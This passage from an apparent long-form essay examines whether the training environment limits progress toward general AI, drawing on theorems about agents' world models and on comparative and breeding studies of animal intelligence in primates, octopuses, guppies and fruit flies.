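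Ngo replied that even an unsolved environment can be the wrong one, if a different environment would bring researchers much closer to general intelligence with the same methods. He suggested, for instance, annotating GPT-3's training text to mark which passages contain good reasoning. He also imagined giving researchers algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they still didn't know what to train on, environments would be the bottleneck. He conceded that the case for such a bottleneck was much weaker for 2020 than for later decades.

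People later made a commercial version of the argument, claiming that better reinforcement learning environments would soon make AI progress much faster than its existing trend. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) mostly dismissed this claim in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. His view is compatible with Ngo's, because improving environments may help keep progress on the trend.

A commenter called Steve doubted that the environment was holding GPT-3 back. Transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, learn more from the same text than older networks do, so a future design might become generally intelligent by training on the same task, even though GPT-3 did not. Ngo answered that the *content* of what a model learns comes from its environment. For example, nobody had given GPT-3 a separate network for each part of speech. He argued that as networks become more powerful and less specialised,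 the environment will increasingly determine whether they use their capacity for general intelligence.

Shah broadly agreed with Ngo. He thought text prediction might be enough after small improvements to the network and the learning algorithm, but doubted it unless someone put a great deal of information into the network's design by hand. By 2022 Ngo sounded less sure about design. In his AXRP interview, he called it a very open question how much structure people must build into their algorithms and how much a system can learn. He gave the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of moves. He thought it would be very hard for a network to discover this method by itself.

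Steve's other, more damaging objection was that language poses a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution, because speaking and understanding speech are each of little use in a population that lacks the other. He suspected that problems like this explain why human intelligence took so long to evolve. A language model doesn't face them, because people have already produced the text. Ngo accepted the point and edited his post. He later went further in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, arguing that chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulated knowledge, while AI systems train in one from the start.

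Human text may be able to stand in for teaching, large groups, norms and vocal ability, which would leave six of the ten switches, with 64 combinations of settings. But Ngo thought text might not supply everything. Physical tool use needs simulations in which an agent can handle objects freely, which video games were far from offering. And human science may not contain enough example theories if a model needs thousands or millions of them before it can invent new ones.

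### What GPT-3 changed

Shah and Ngo both moved towards the easy-paths hypothesis because of GPT-3. The possibility of hard paths had been one of Shah's main reasons for expecting general AI later than many of his colleagues did. After seeing how many kinds of task GPT-3 could do, he thought it more likely that designing the environment would not be too hard, and he expected general AI sooner than he had before. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

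He did not give up the hypothesis. GPT-3 had some human-like concepts, but he was less sure that it could reason, and he found it plausible that training on text alone would level off before producing a model that could. In that case, GPT-3 would be another impressive result on a task that turned out not to require general intelligence. That would make it the same type of evidence as the chess and Go programs, though much weaker.

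Later language models reason far better than GPT-3, but companies trained them with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. It is therefore hard to tell whether text was nearly enough, or whether the gains from text had levelled off and developers needed another environment.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued for something close to the easy-paths hypothesis. They claimed that maximising a reward in a complex environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language, social skill and generalisation, so a designer would not need a separate objective for each. Their example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them, remember those places and mislead other squirrels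 that might steal them.

The argument is persuasive about what a very successful squirrel would be able to do, but a designer can't learn from it how to produce one. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and accepted that people can construct environments in which learning fails. They also set aside the question a designer needs answered, which is what environment would produce the most intelligence.

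Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that an agent should keep a separate score for each goal rather than combine them all into a single number. They argued that intelligent agents often have to balance conflicting goals and change the balance when circumstances change.

Animals raise a different difficulty. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that survival and reproduction come far too late to be useful learning signals for a brain, so evolution gave brains many intermediate rewards, for food and warmth but also for play, exploration and social bonding. A defender of *Reward is Enough* could answer that natural selection produced all these rewards from a simple score, the number of surviving offspring, but it did so through the kind of search a designer wants to avoid. A designer who wants an animal's speed of learning may therefore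 have to design the intermediate rewards herself instead of relying on a simple reward alone.

### No free lunch

No environment can produce a learner that is best at everything. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search in their "no free lunch" theorems of 1997. They showed that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples.

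A small example shows why. A learner has studied some yes-or-no questions and must answer ten new ones, which have 1,024 possible answer keys. Whatever the learner writes, it averages exactly five correct answers across all the keys, because for each question half the keys have "yes" and half have "no". A learner that looks for patterns scores higher on the keys that continue the pattern, but its lower scores on the keys that break it cancel the gain.

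This doesn't rule out general intelligence, because real problems aren't spread evenly across every logical possibility. Few of them look like coin tosses, as most of the 1,024 sheets do. But it does mean that a system is general only relative to some distribution of tasks, so a designer has to decide which tasks she cares about.

The same theorem applies to her own search. If the successful settings of the ten switches followed no pattern, she could test 1,023 of them and learn nothing about the last. Any shortcut depends on a pattern, such as a few features that account for most successes.

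### What a competent agent must have learned

In the AXRP interview, Ngo suggested that memorised tricks are no longer enough when an agent faces a wide range of environments, has to act over long periods, or gets very little data. Two theorems from Google DeepMind formalise parts of this idea using an agent's *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must keep making good decisions after its environment changes. They prove that such an agent must have learned a *causal model*, which specifies which things influence which, and how strongly, so that it can predict the effects of interfering with them. Their assumptions are demanding:

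- The agent makes one decision, which does not itself alter the environment. Diagnosing a patient counts, but steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works.
- The agent copes, without retraining, with every "local" change to any variable and every random mixture of such changes. Someone tells it what has changed.

If the agent's decisions are always optimal, they contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success. This holds for almost all such tasks, and the exceptions need finely tuned numbers. If the agent has a small regret δ, the reconstructed probabilities P′ satisfy

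|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ)

where P stands for the true probabilities and γ(δ) is an error that is zero at δ = 0 and at first grows in proportion to δ. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. An inspector scores a point for scrapping a faulty part or shipping a sound one, but she can't tell which is which. We tell her that, with probability q, we have swapped the part for a faulty one. As we raise q from zero, she ships everything until q = 0.375 and then starts scrapping. At that point, a part must be equally likely to be faulty or sound. If p is the ordinary fault rate, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so we can infer from her choices alone that p = 0.2. Richens and Everitt's proof works similarly, by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

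### Long goals in one world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Here a *world model* is an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe, and its rules never change. There are at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is deterministic, and it must handle all goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each true probability P that satisfies

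|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that fails less often or can handle longer goals must have learned a more accurate model. For a transition that happens half the time, the error of an agent with δ = 0.1 can be as large as 0.24 if its goals have up to 11 steps, so the model may be poor. With goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.075. An agent with δ = 0.9 might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its error is at most 0.071 if its goals can have 1,001 steps.

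The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot will push a sticking door 100 times, and must first bet on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times. If a perfect robot switches from "more" to "at most" when k reaches 70, we can infer that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals in a single immediate step, it can be optimal at all of them while its behaviour reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. A designer who wants agents to learn a world model therefore has a reason to set longer tasks.

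They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a bound for this more realistic case, where the agent does well only on average and may act randomly:

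average error ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c + (a term that shrinks like 1/n)

Here δ̄ is the average regret, and t and c are constants, with c less than 1. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, so this bound never falls below the average regret. The result that even a mostly failing agent must have an excellent model depends on the agent meeting the minimum standard on *every* goal the proof uses.

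Nayebi extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment, which need something like a memory of what they cannot currently see. He also stresses that the structure an agent must have depends on the tasks. No theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that none of its goals test.

### Does this make the ten features unnecessary?

Richens and colleagues think their result could make unnecessary the theories that human abilities arose from special pressures such as social complexity or uncertain food supplies. The goals in their proof are simple navigation choices for a single agent. An animal that had to get these right first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, would need a world model, and a world model can support planning, imagination and, with further assumptions, causal reasoning. If so, general intelligence could arise with most of Ngo's switches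 off.

The theorem doesn't prove that much. Many animals navigate well but don't do algebra, so either they fall far short of the range of goals in the theorem, or a model of one's surroundings isn't enough for general intelligence. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which, taken literally, rules out death.

"World model" is also a weaker term here than it sounds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term has many meanings and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour contains information about its environment, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right response to every goal would satisfy the theorem. The model covers only that environment, so an agent with a perfect model of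 a maze may know nothing about cooking.

Still, the proof needs only a small fraction of all possible goals, and Richens and colleagues infer that there are sets of simple tasks whose mastery gives an agent enough knowledge, in principle, for any task in the same environment. Such a set would be useful to an environment designer. Nayebi estimates its size at roughly (steps per goal) × (number of actions) × (number of states)². That is 100,000 goals for the 20-state test world with 50-step goals, and it would be 250 trillion for a world with a million states and the same number of actions and steps.

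### From "must have" to "will find"

The theorems help answer Ngo's question about what the best agents are like, but not his question about how smooth the path to them is, because the theorems don't model training.

Suppose a lock opens only after one particular sequence of 20 moves, each in one of four directions. Any agent that reliably opens it must know the sequence. But a learner that gets no feedback until the lock opens has to find that sequence among 4^20, or about a trillion, possibilities. If the lock clicks after each correct move, the learner needs at most 80 tries. A theorem about successful agents applies equally to both locks, so it doesn't capture the difference in how hard they are to learn, which is what a designer needs to know.

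The training data may also lack the necessary information. Richens and Everitt explain that their result implies an incentive to learn a causal model during training, but does not make a simple reward sufficient, since no agent can learn a model that its data do not determine. For instance, records of rain and umbrella use fit both the theory that rain causes umbrella use and the theory that umbrella use causes rain. Without further assumptions, more of the same records can't distinguish the two theories, but handing out umbrellas on sunny days and checking whether it rains can.

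Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, whereas an agent that must adapt to changes in the environment does need to know this. Varying how the environment works therefore demands more causal knowledge than varying only the goals, which gives designers a reason to vary both. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent produces that knowledge or a simpler strategy that happens to work in the training environments.

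## Evidence from animals: species comparisons and breeding experiments

Evolution has run the kind of search that those theorems leave out, and a few of the many lineages it produced became clever. Biologists have spent decades trying to work out which features of the environment made the difference, and most of their answers fall into two groups. According to the *social brain hypothesis*, the hard part of life is dealing with other members of the same species, because an animal in a group has to keep track of allies, rivals and cheats. Ecological hypotheses emphasise the difficulty of finding food, getting it out of shells and husks, and obtaining enough energy from it to run a large brain. Large groups and energy-rich meat, both on Ngo's list of ancestral features, therefore belong to rival theories.

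### Group size or diet?

Robin Dunbar made the best-known case for the social side in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He compared about three dozen genera by their neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Primates with higher ratios lived in larger groups. The line he fitted was

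log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

For humans, whose ratio is about 4.1, the formula predicts a group size of 148. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the idea that people can maintain about 150 relationships. The share of fruit in the diet showed no correlation with the ratio. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien writes that graphs of these two results convinced her when she was a student.

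*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) covers more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). The researchers classed each species as eating leaves, fruit, both, or a diet that included animal protein, and recorded its group size, social system and mating system. After allowing for body size and how closely the species are related, they found that diet predicted brain size and the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. These results do not directly contradict Dunbar's, because he measured the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain and DeCasien's team measured the whole brain.

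Among land carnivores, flesh-eaters have the largest brains for their size and insect-eaters the smallest, according to *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*. Fruit and flesh are both rich in energy, but both also take some finding or catching, so these results don't show whether diet matters because of the energy it provides or the thinking needed to get it. An environment designer can ignore fruit if it helped only by supplying energy to the brain, but she may want to build a similar challenge into her tasks if what mattered was remembering which trees ripen when.

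### Self-control in 36 species

Brain size is only an indirect measure of what an animal can do. *The evolution of self-control* (Evan MacLean and colleagues, 2014) tested behaviour directly in 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched someone move it, and had to avoid searching in the old place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open side of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall.

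Absolute brain volume predicted a species' score best, considerably better than brain volume adjusted for body mass. Among primates, species with more varied diets scored higher, and group size was not a strong predictor. This was a second result in favour of diet, and it did not use brain size as a proxy for ability.

Results from birds soon cast doubt on the finding about brain volume. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) reported an average score of 80 per cent for great tits, almost as high as the scores of crows and apes. A great tit's brain has 3 per cent of the volume of a raven's and 0.1 per cent of a chimpanzee's.

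The link with diet is also inconsistent. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* describes a test of waiting for a better reward. African greys, which eat many foods, outperformed macaws, including two macaw species that specialise in a few. But pheasants that did poorly on versions of the cylinder task had wider diets, according to the review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*.

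The tasks may also reveal little about intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* disputes that MacLean's results explain how self-control evolved. The crow study, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, distinguishes giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is among the most demanding forms of self-control, from holding back a movement, which is among the least. The cylinder task tests the second, so an animal can do very well on it and still be unable to plan.

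### An energy budget for the human brain

A correlation can't show whether a challenge caused brains to grow. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to identify causes with a mathematical model in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). In the model, a growing individual divides its energy between its brain, its reproductive tissue and the rest of its body. The brain produces skill, which helps the individual obtain energy, and selection favours the growth schedule that leaves the most offspring. González-Forero and Gardner used measurements of how much energy each tissue needs, then varied the kind of challenge that individuals needed skill to overcome.

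The model included four kinds of challenge. In an ecological challenge, an individual faces nature alone, for instance by digging up roots. In a cooperative one, it faces nature with partners. The other two are competition between individuals and between groups. The model produced adults with brains and bodies of human size when the challenges were 60 per cent ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals appeared unimportant. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because an individual could rely partly on its partners' skill instead of growing a larger brain.

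This is a better argument than another correlation, because it gives a mechanism by which each challenge would change the brain. But the percentages are from the mixture of challenges that best reproduces one species, and they depend on how the model converts skill into energy. The model also treats skill as a single quantity, so it can't distinguish an ancestor who was very good at digging from one who was good at many things.

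A later version of the model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), reproduces the growth of the brain in seven species of the human lineage without direct selection for larger brains. Selection acts on fertility, and brain size increases with it because the same developmental process affects both. This happens only under certain conditions, including a challenging ecology and something like a culture that accumulates knowledge. If this is right, it is a mistake to ask what large brains were selected *for*, although the environment still matters.

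### Apes, crows and octopuses

Octopuses are a hard test of the social hypothesis because they evolved intelligence separately from us and most of them live alone. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, registered their predictions in advance and went through 3,933 papers to collect data on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. After allowing for body size and relatedness, they found that species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains than species of the open water, by 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 1.07). Brains were also larger in species that live in shallower water. Both habitats tend to have more food and a wider variety of animals.

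Species that live in groups had, if anything, smaller brains (−0.26, interval −0.60 to 0.17). The theory behind the study predicted a weak, absent or negative relationship, so little except a clear positive result would have contradicted it. Eleven species that tolerate company without really living in groups had somewhat larger brains than solitary ones, but these species are a mixed collection and the interval just includes zero.

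The theory comes from a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues. It assumes that larger brains are a greater burden on an animal but can hold more knowledge that helps it survive or breed. Under most settings, animals evolve to learn mainly by trial and error, and their brains still grow if the surroundings are rich enough. Under fewer settings, they come to rely on learning from each other. Only a narrow range leads to extreme reliance on social learning and the runaway growth of culture seen in humans. This resembles Ngo's hard-paths hypothesis, at least for the final stretch to human intelligence, but a simulation with such simple assumptions can't show how narrow the path was in nature.

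Group living can't be necessary for a large brain or flexible problem-solving, because octopuses have both and mostly live alone. They use tools, navigate and sometimes play. Most live short lives, receive little or no parental care, and die after breeding once, so long childhoods and teaching aren't necessary either. Ape and crow brains are built very differently from octopus brains, but all three groups can handle objects, with hands, beaks or arms, and some members of each group work hard to get at hidden food. A designer might take this as a hint to include tasks that involve manipulating objects, though three cases can't show that such tasks are required.

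Group living is not sufficient for intelligence either, since herring also live in groups. The more serious limitation is that octopuses lack human abilities such as mathematics. A feature can be unnecessary for an octopus's level of intelligence and still be necessary for ours. Only one lineage has reached our level, so we cannot check which features are necessary by comparing it with others that have.

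### Why the studies disagree

A comparison of many species may reflect only a few independent evolutionary events. If sixty species of monkey inherited both group living and large brains from one ancestor, the traits may have appeared together only once, which could be a coincidence. Modern methods account for the expected resemblance between related species, but they can't make up for a lack of independent origins. In Basava's data, every species that lives in groups belongs to the squid and cuttlefish branch. The researchers repeated their analysis within that branch, where the effect was again negative and uncertain, but they couldn't do the same for octopuses because none of the octopus species live in groups.

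The proposed causes also vary together. A fruit-eater usually needs a larger home range than a leaf-eater because fruit is more scattered than leaves, and both diet and range are related to body size. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) fitted all 64 possible combinations of six common predictors of primate brain size. Which predictors appeared to matter depended on which others were in the model, so a researcher who tries only a few combinations can easily get a clear answer that someone else will fail to reproduce. They concluded that the data gave no reason to favor any of the hypotheses they examined as the main one.

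Results can depend as much on the measurements as on the model. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton (2017) analysed two large datasets. Both linked brain size to ecological variables such as home range and diet, and gave little support for a link to group size. But the details differed between the datasets even with the same species and predictors. Estimates of Dunbar's number also vary with the statistical method. When Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind recalculated it in 2021, one method put the average human group between 69 and 109 and another between 16 and 42. The 95 per cent intervals ran from 4 to 520 and from 2 to 336, respectively.

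"Sociality" may also be too crude a category. Wildebeest and baboons both live in groups, but a baboon has to know who outranks whom. According to the studies that Basava and colleagues review, birds in groups of 5 to 30 have larger brains for their size than solitary birds or those in big flocks, and the largest-brained whales and dolphins live in mid-sized groups. Solitary African mole-rats have larger brains than social ones. In carnivores, an apparent link between sociality and brain size probably came from the dog family alone.

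These findings don't rule out the social hypothesis. A recent meta-analysis, also covered in Basava's review, combined comparisons between species with studies within species and of individual development, and found an overall positive relationship between sociality and cognition. Most of those studies were of primates, other mammals and birds. On present evidence, ecology predicts brain size in primates and cephalopods better than sociality does, while there is some support for the idea that sociality influences what animals can do. This evidence does not justify building an environment around either one alone.

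### Breeding guppies for brain size

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by choosing which animals breed. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues did this with guppies. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living guppy, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents and weighing their brains. They scored each fish by how much heavier its brain was than expected for its body length, then added the two parents' scores. Offspring of the highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained one.

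They ran this three times in parallel, starting each time with 75 pairs. The published accounts differ on how strict the selection was. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) gives the top and bottom 20 per cent, while *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) gives 25 per cent. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by about 9 per cent in relative brain size, while body size stayed the same.

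This is a difference between two selected lines, and ordinary guppies lie somewhere between them. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) compared both lines with the original population after three generations. Brains in the large-brained lines were only about 4 per cent heavier. In the small-brained lines they were 8.1 per cent lighter in males and 2.8 per cent lighter in females, so about two-thirds of the difference between the male lines came from the decrease in the small-brained lines. The learning tests compared the selected lines only with each other, so they can't show whether breeding for large brains produced fish that learn better than ordinary guppies or breeding for small brains produced fish that learn worse.

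Large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, according to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth*. Because of such drawbacks, nature may not select for intelligence even when it could.

### What the guppies could learn

In the first test, females learned to find food beside a card showing either two or four symbols. When the experimenters later showed the cards without food, large-brained females were more likely to choose the right one. Males showed no such difference. The researchers suspected that food was the wrong reward for males, so in the 2014 experiment they used a maze with a receptive female at the end. They put 36 males through it once a day for two weeks. Over the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average and small-brained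 males took 86.

The maze result supports a difference in learning, but less firmly than the final times suggest. Twelve of the 36 males failed to finish on the first day, so the researchers left them out of that day's analysis. Large-brained males also tended to start more slowly, which made their improvement look steeper. When the researchers excluded the first day, the difference in learning rate was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.064, where P is the chance of a difference at least this large if the lines learned equally fast).

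The most informative test for generality produced a null result. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 females to push aside a red or yellow disc to get food. They swapped the rewarded colour ten times, each time after 30 trials and a two-day break. An animal that works out the rule (switch when a colour stops yielding food) should adapt faster with each swap, which would be a small example of learning something that applies beyond the immediate problem.

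Both lines got worse over the reversals. By the last day of the tenth reversal, small-brained fish chose correctly 63 per cent of the time and large-brained fish 68 per cent, compared with 93 and 98 per cent when they had first learned the colours. Large-brained fish learned faster within each reversal, but they also made more mistakes on the first trial after the break. Boussard and colleagues took these mistakes as a sign of better memory, since a fish that remembered the old colour would go straight to it. A fish that had learned that a swap followed every break would also have got this trial right, but nothing else in the small-brained fish's scores suggests that they had learned this.

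Since no fish learned the rule, the test couldn't show which line was better at learning it. It does suggest that this much extra brain wasn't enough to let guppies form such rules, as some birds do.

The researchers also tested whether large brains helped in conditions closer to natural life. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies and one pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies, into each of six artificial streams. When the experiment ended, 50 per cent of large-brained females and 44 per cent of small-brained females had survived, compared with 38 per cent of large-brained males and 40 per cent of small-brained males. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier to see and cancelled any benefit. In van der Bijl's experiment, large-brained females spent less time than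 small-brained females approaching a model predator to inspect it, and males again showed no difference.

Selection for brain size also changed several other traits. Large-brained fish explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, and a calm, curious fish may learn more in an unfamiliar tank without being any cleverer. In the maze, the two lines left the starting area equally quickly on the first day, which is evidence against this explanation for the maze results but doesn't rule it out for other tests.

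### The dispute over the first test

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe criticized the symbol experiment in 2013. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied to five objections in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

Healy and Rowe suggested that small-brained fish might not have fed during training, and so had no chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might have been hungrier and more motivated. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the training food was the only food the fish received, so all of them must have eaten it. They added that, in a separate experiment, the large- and small-brained lines were equally willing to eat an unfamiliar pellet. The first reply is good, but the second is weaker because a test of 24 fish could easily miss a moderate difference.

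Another possibility was that large-brained fish already preferred the card with four symbols. The lines did not differ significantly in preference among untrained fish (P = 0.192) but did among trained fish (P = 0.006). This does not show that training made the difference, because the researchers needed to test whether the gap between the lines was larger with training than without it.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection about the symbols. During training, the card with four symbols had small ones and the card with two had large ones, so that both had the same total area of ink. In the final test, all the symbols were the same size. Kotrschal and colleagues argued that this is a standard way to make sure that fish respond to number, and that a problem with it could explain a failure to find a difference, but not a difference that was found. However, both number and symbol size predicted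 the food during training. If more of the small-brained fish had learned to go to the big symbols, they would have lost their clue in the test and looked as if they had learned nothing. The experiment would then have found a difference in what the lines learned rather than in how well they learn.

Healy and Rowe also wondered whether large-brained fish paid more attention to visual cues, and small-brained ones to smell. Kotrschal and colleagues thought this unlikely because the relative sizes of the brain's regions hadn't changed. The later experiments make the original conclusion more credible, since each would need a different alternative explanation, but they don't show that it applies to other species. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic, in *scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was concerned about extending the conclusion beyond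 guppies and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice.

### Fruit flies that had to learn

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected for learning itself, whereas the guppy breeders had selected for brain size and hoped that ability would follow. They offered flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one flavoured with orange and one with pineapple, and added bitter quinine to one of them. A few hours later they offered fresh jellies without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations, so an inborn dislike of orange would have been an advantage in one generation and a disadvantage in the next.

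From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies were markedly better than unselected ones at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter. By the end of the experiment, after 51 generations, they learned faster and remembered for longer. This was a clear success for designed selection, because the experimenters chose the ability they wanted, removed an obvious shortcut, and got the ability within about two years' worth of laboratory generations.

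Flies selected for learning did worse in other ways, as the guppies did. Mery and Kawecki reported in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) that larvae from the selected lines competed less well for scarce food, whether or not they had anything to learn. Burger and colleagues found in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) that flies selected for learning had lifespans 15 per cent shorter, and that flies selected for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young.

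### When change favours learning

People often say that a changing environment favours learning, but some kinds of change make learning useless. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens (2009) separated two kinds in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Suppose a fly has to choose between two jellies. Let p be the chance that the jelly that was best for most of its ancestors is also best for it, and let q be the chance that its own early experience points to the right one. A fly with a fixed preference for the ancestral choice succeeds with probability p, and a fly that follows its experience succeeds with probability q. Learning is therefore favoured when

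q > p

or when q exceeds p by enough to cover the cost, if learning has one.

If the best jelly changes at random between generations (p = 0.5) but one taste reliably reveals which is bitter (q = 1), a fly that learns always chooses correctly, while a fly with a fixed preference is right half the time. If the best jelly is nearly always the same (p = 0.9) and experience often misleads (q = 0.7), the fly that learns does worse than the one with a fixed preference. Change between generations therefore favours learning because it lowers p, while change between a fly's first taste and its final choice works against learning because it lowers q.

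Dunlap and Stephens varied the two factors in populations of fruit flies for 30 generations, again using quinine. Some patterns of change led to better learning, while others selected against it, broadly as the model predicts. This gives environment designers more specific guidance than adding variety. They should change what works between episodes and keep the evidence within each episode reliable enough to reveal it. For example, a designer can generate a new maze for each attempt, but if the walls also move at random every few seconds, the agent can't learn the layout by exploring.

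### General ability or a narrow trait?

The oldest famous attempt to breed clever animals is discouraging. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for making few or many errors in a particular maze, and after several generations the "bright" and "dull" lines hardly overlapped in their number of errors. In 1949, L. V. Searle tested descendants of both lines on a range of other measures, including different mazes. The bright rats were not generally better, because Tryon had selected for doing well in his maze. They were more strongly motivated by food, and the dull rats were more easily upset by the moving parts of the apparatus.

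Breeding fruit flies for learning in one task also improved their learning in another. In *Experimental evolution of olfactory memory in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007) taught flies to associate a smell with a mechanical shock, then let them choose between two arms of a small maze. Flies from seven lines bred with Mery and Kawecki's bitter-jelly method learned this better than flies from five unselected lines. The punishment, setting and required action all differed from those used in the breeding, so selection had improved something broader than egg-laying. But both tasks involve learning to avoid a smell or flavour that came with something unpleasant, so the transfer is very narrow by the standards of general intelligence.

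Dunlap and Stephens showed how selection can narrow what animals learn well. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), they paired quinine with colours and with smells, and made one kind of pairing more reliable than the other. After 40 generations, flies from populations where smells were reliable and colours weren't had become better at learning about smells and worse at learning about colours. Selection had favoured learning only where the cues were reliable. If a designer makes one channel of information consistently useless during training, the resulting learner may no longer use it.

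The guppies are harder to classify because the breeders selected for brain size rather than performance on a task. Large-brained fish did better with symbols, in a maze and, among females, against predators, a wider range of gains than Tryon's rats showed. But the advantages depended on sex and reward, and didn't extend to learning a rule in the reversal test. Selecting for a larger general-purpose organ may give broader gains than selecting for performance on one task, but nobody has compared the two directly in the same species.

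### Using up what was already there

All these animals changed too quickly for new mutations to have contributed much. Chen and colleagues attribute the guppies' response to genetic variants already present in the founding population, because every replicate changed in the same direction within a few generations. They found only one gene whose activity in the front part of the brain differed clearly between the large-brained and small-brained lines. That gene, *Angiopoietin-1*, helps control blood vessel growth, and reducing its activity in zebrafish larvae produced smaller brains.

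This may be peculiar to the guppies the breeders started with. Reyes, Bittar and colleagues (2022), in *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations*, studied 18 populations in Colombia and found that brain size varied with habitat and with the number of predator species. In the four populations where they measured *Angiopoietin-1*, they detected no relationship between its activity and brain size. The proportions of the brain's regions also differed between wild populations, unlike in the laboratory lines. Natural environments seem to have changed guppy brains through more than one mechanism.

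Breeding experiments select and combine existing gene variants that have already survived natural selection, and the fish or flies start with a working brain, eyes and a capacity to learn. Someone who evolves a learner from random parameters starts with none of these. The experiments show that selection can quickly improve an existing capacity, but they provide little evidence about how long it takes to build one.

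The early pace of change could be misleading. The large-brained guppies gained about 4 per cent in brain size over three generations. At that rate, a guppy's brain would triple in size in about 84 generations. Our own ancestors' brains took around four million years to triple, or well over 100,000 generations. Perhaps the disadvantages of a larger brain slowed its growth, or perhaps the right mutations took a long time to appear.

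## Simulated evolution with goals chosen by the experimenter

In a simulation, evolution can start from random genomes instead of a working animal, and the experimenter can repeat the run and change only the goal.

### Goals that keep changing

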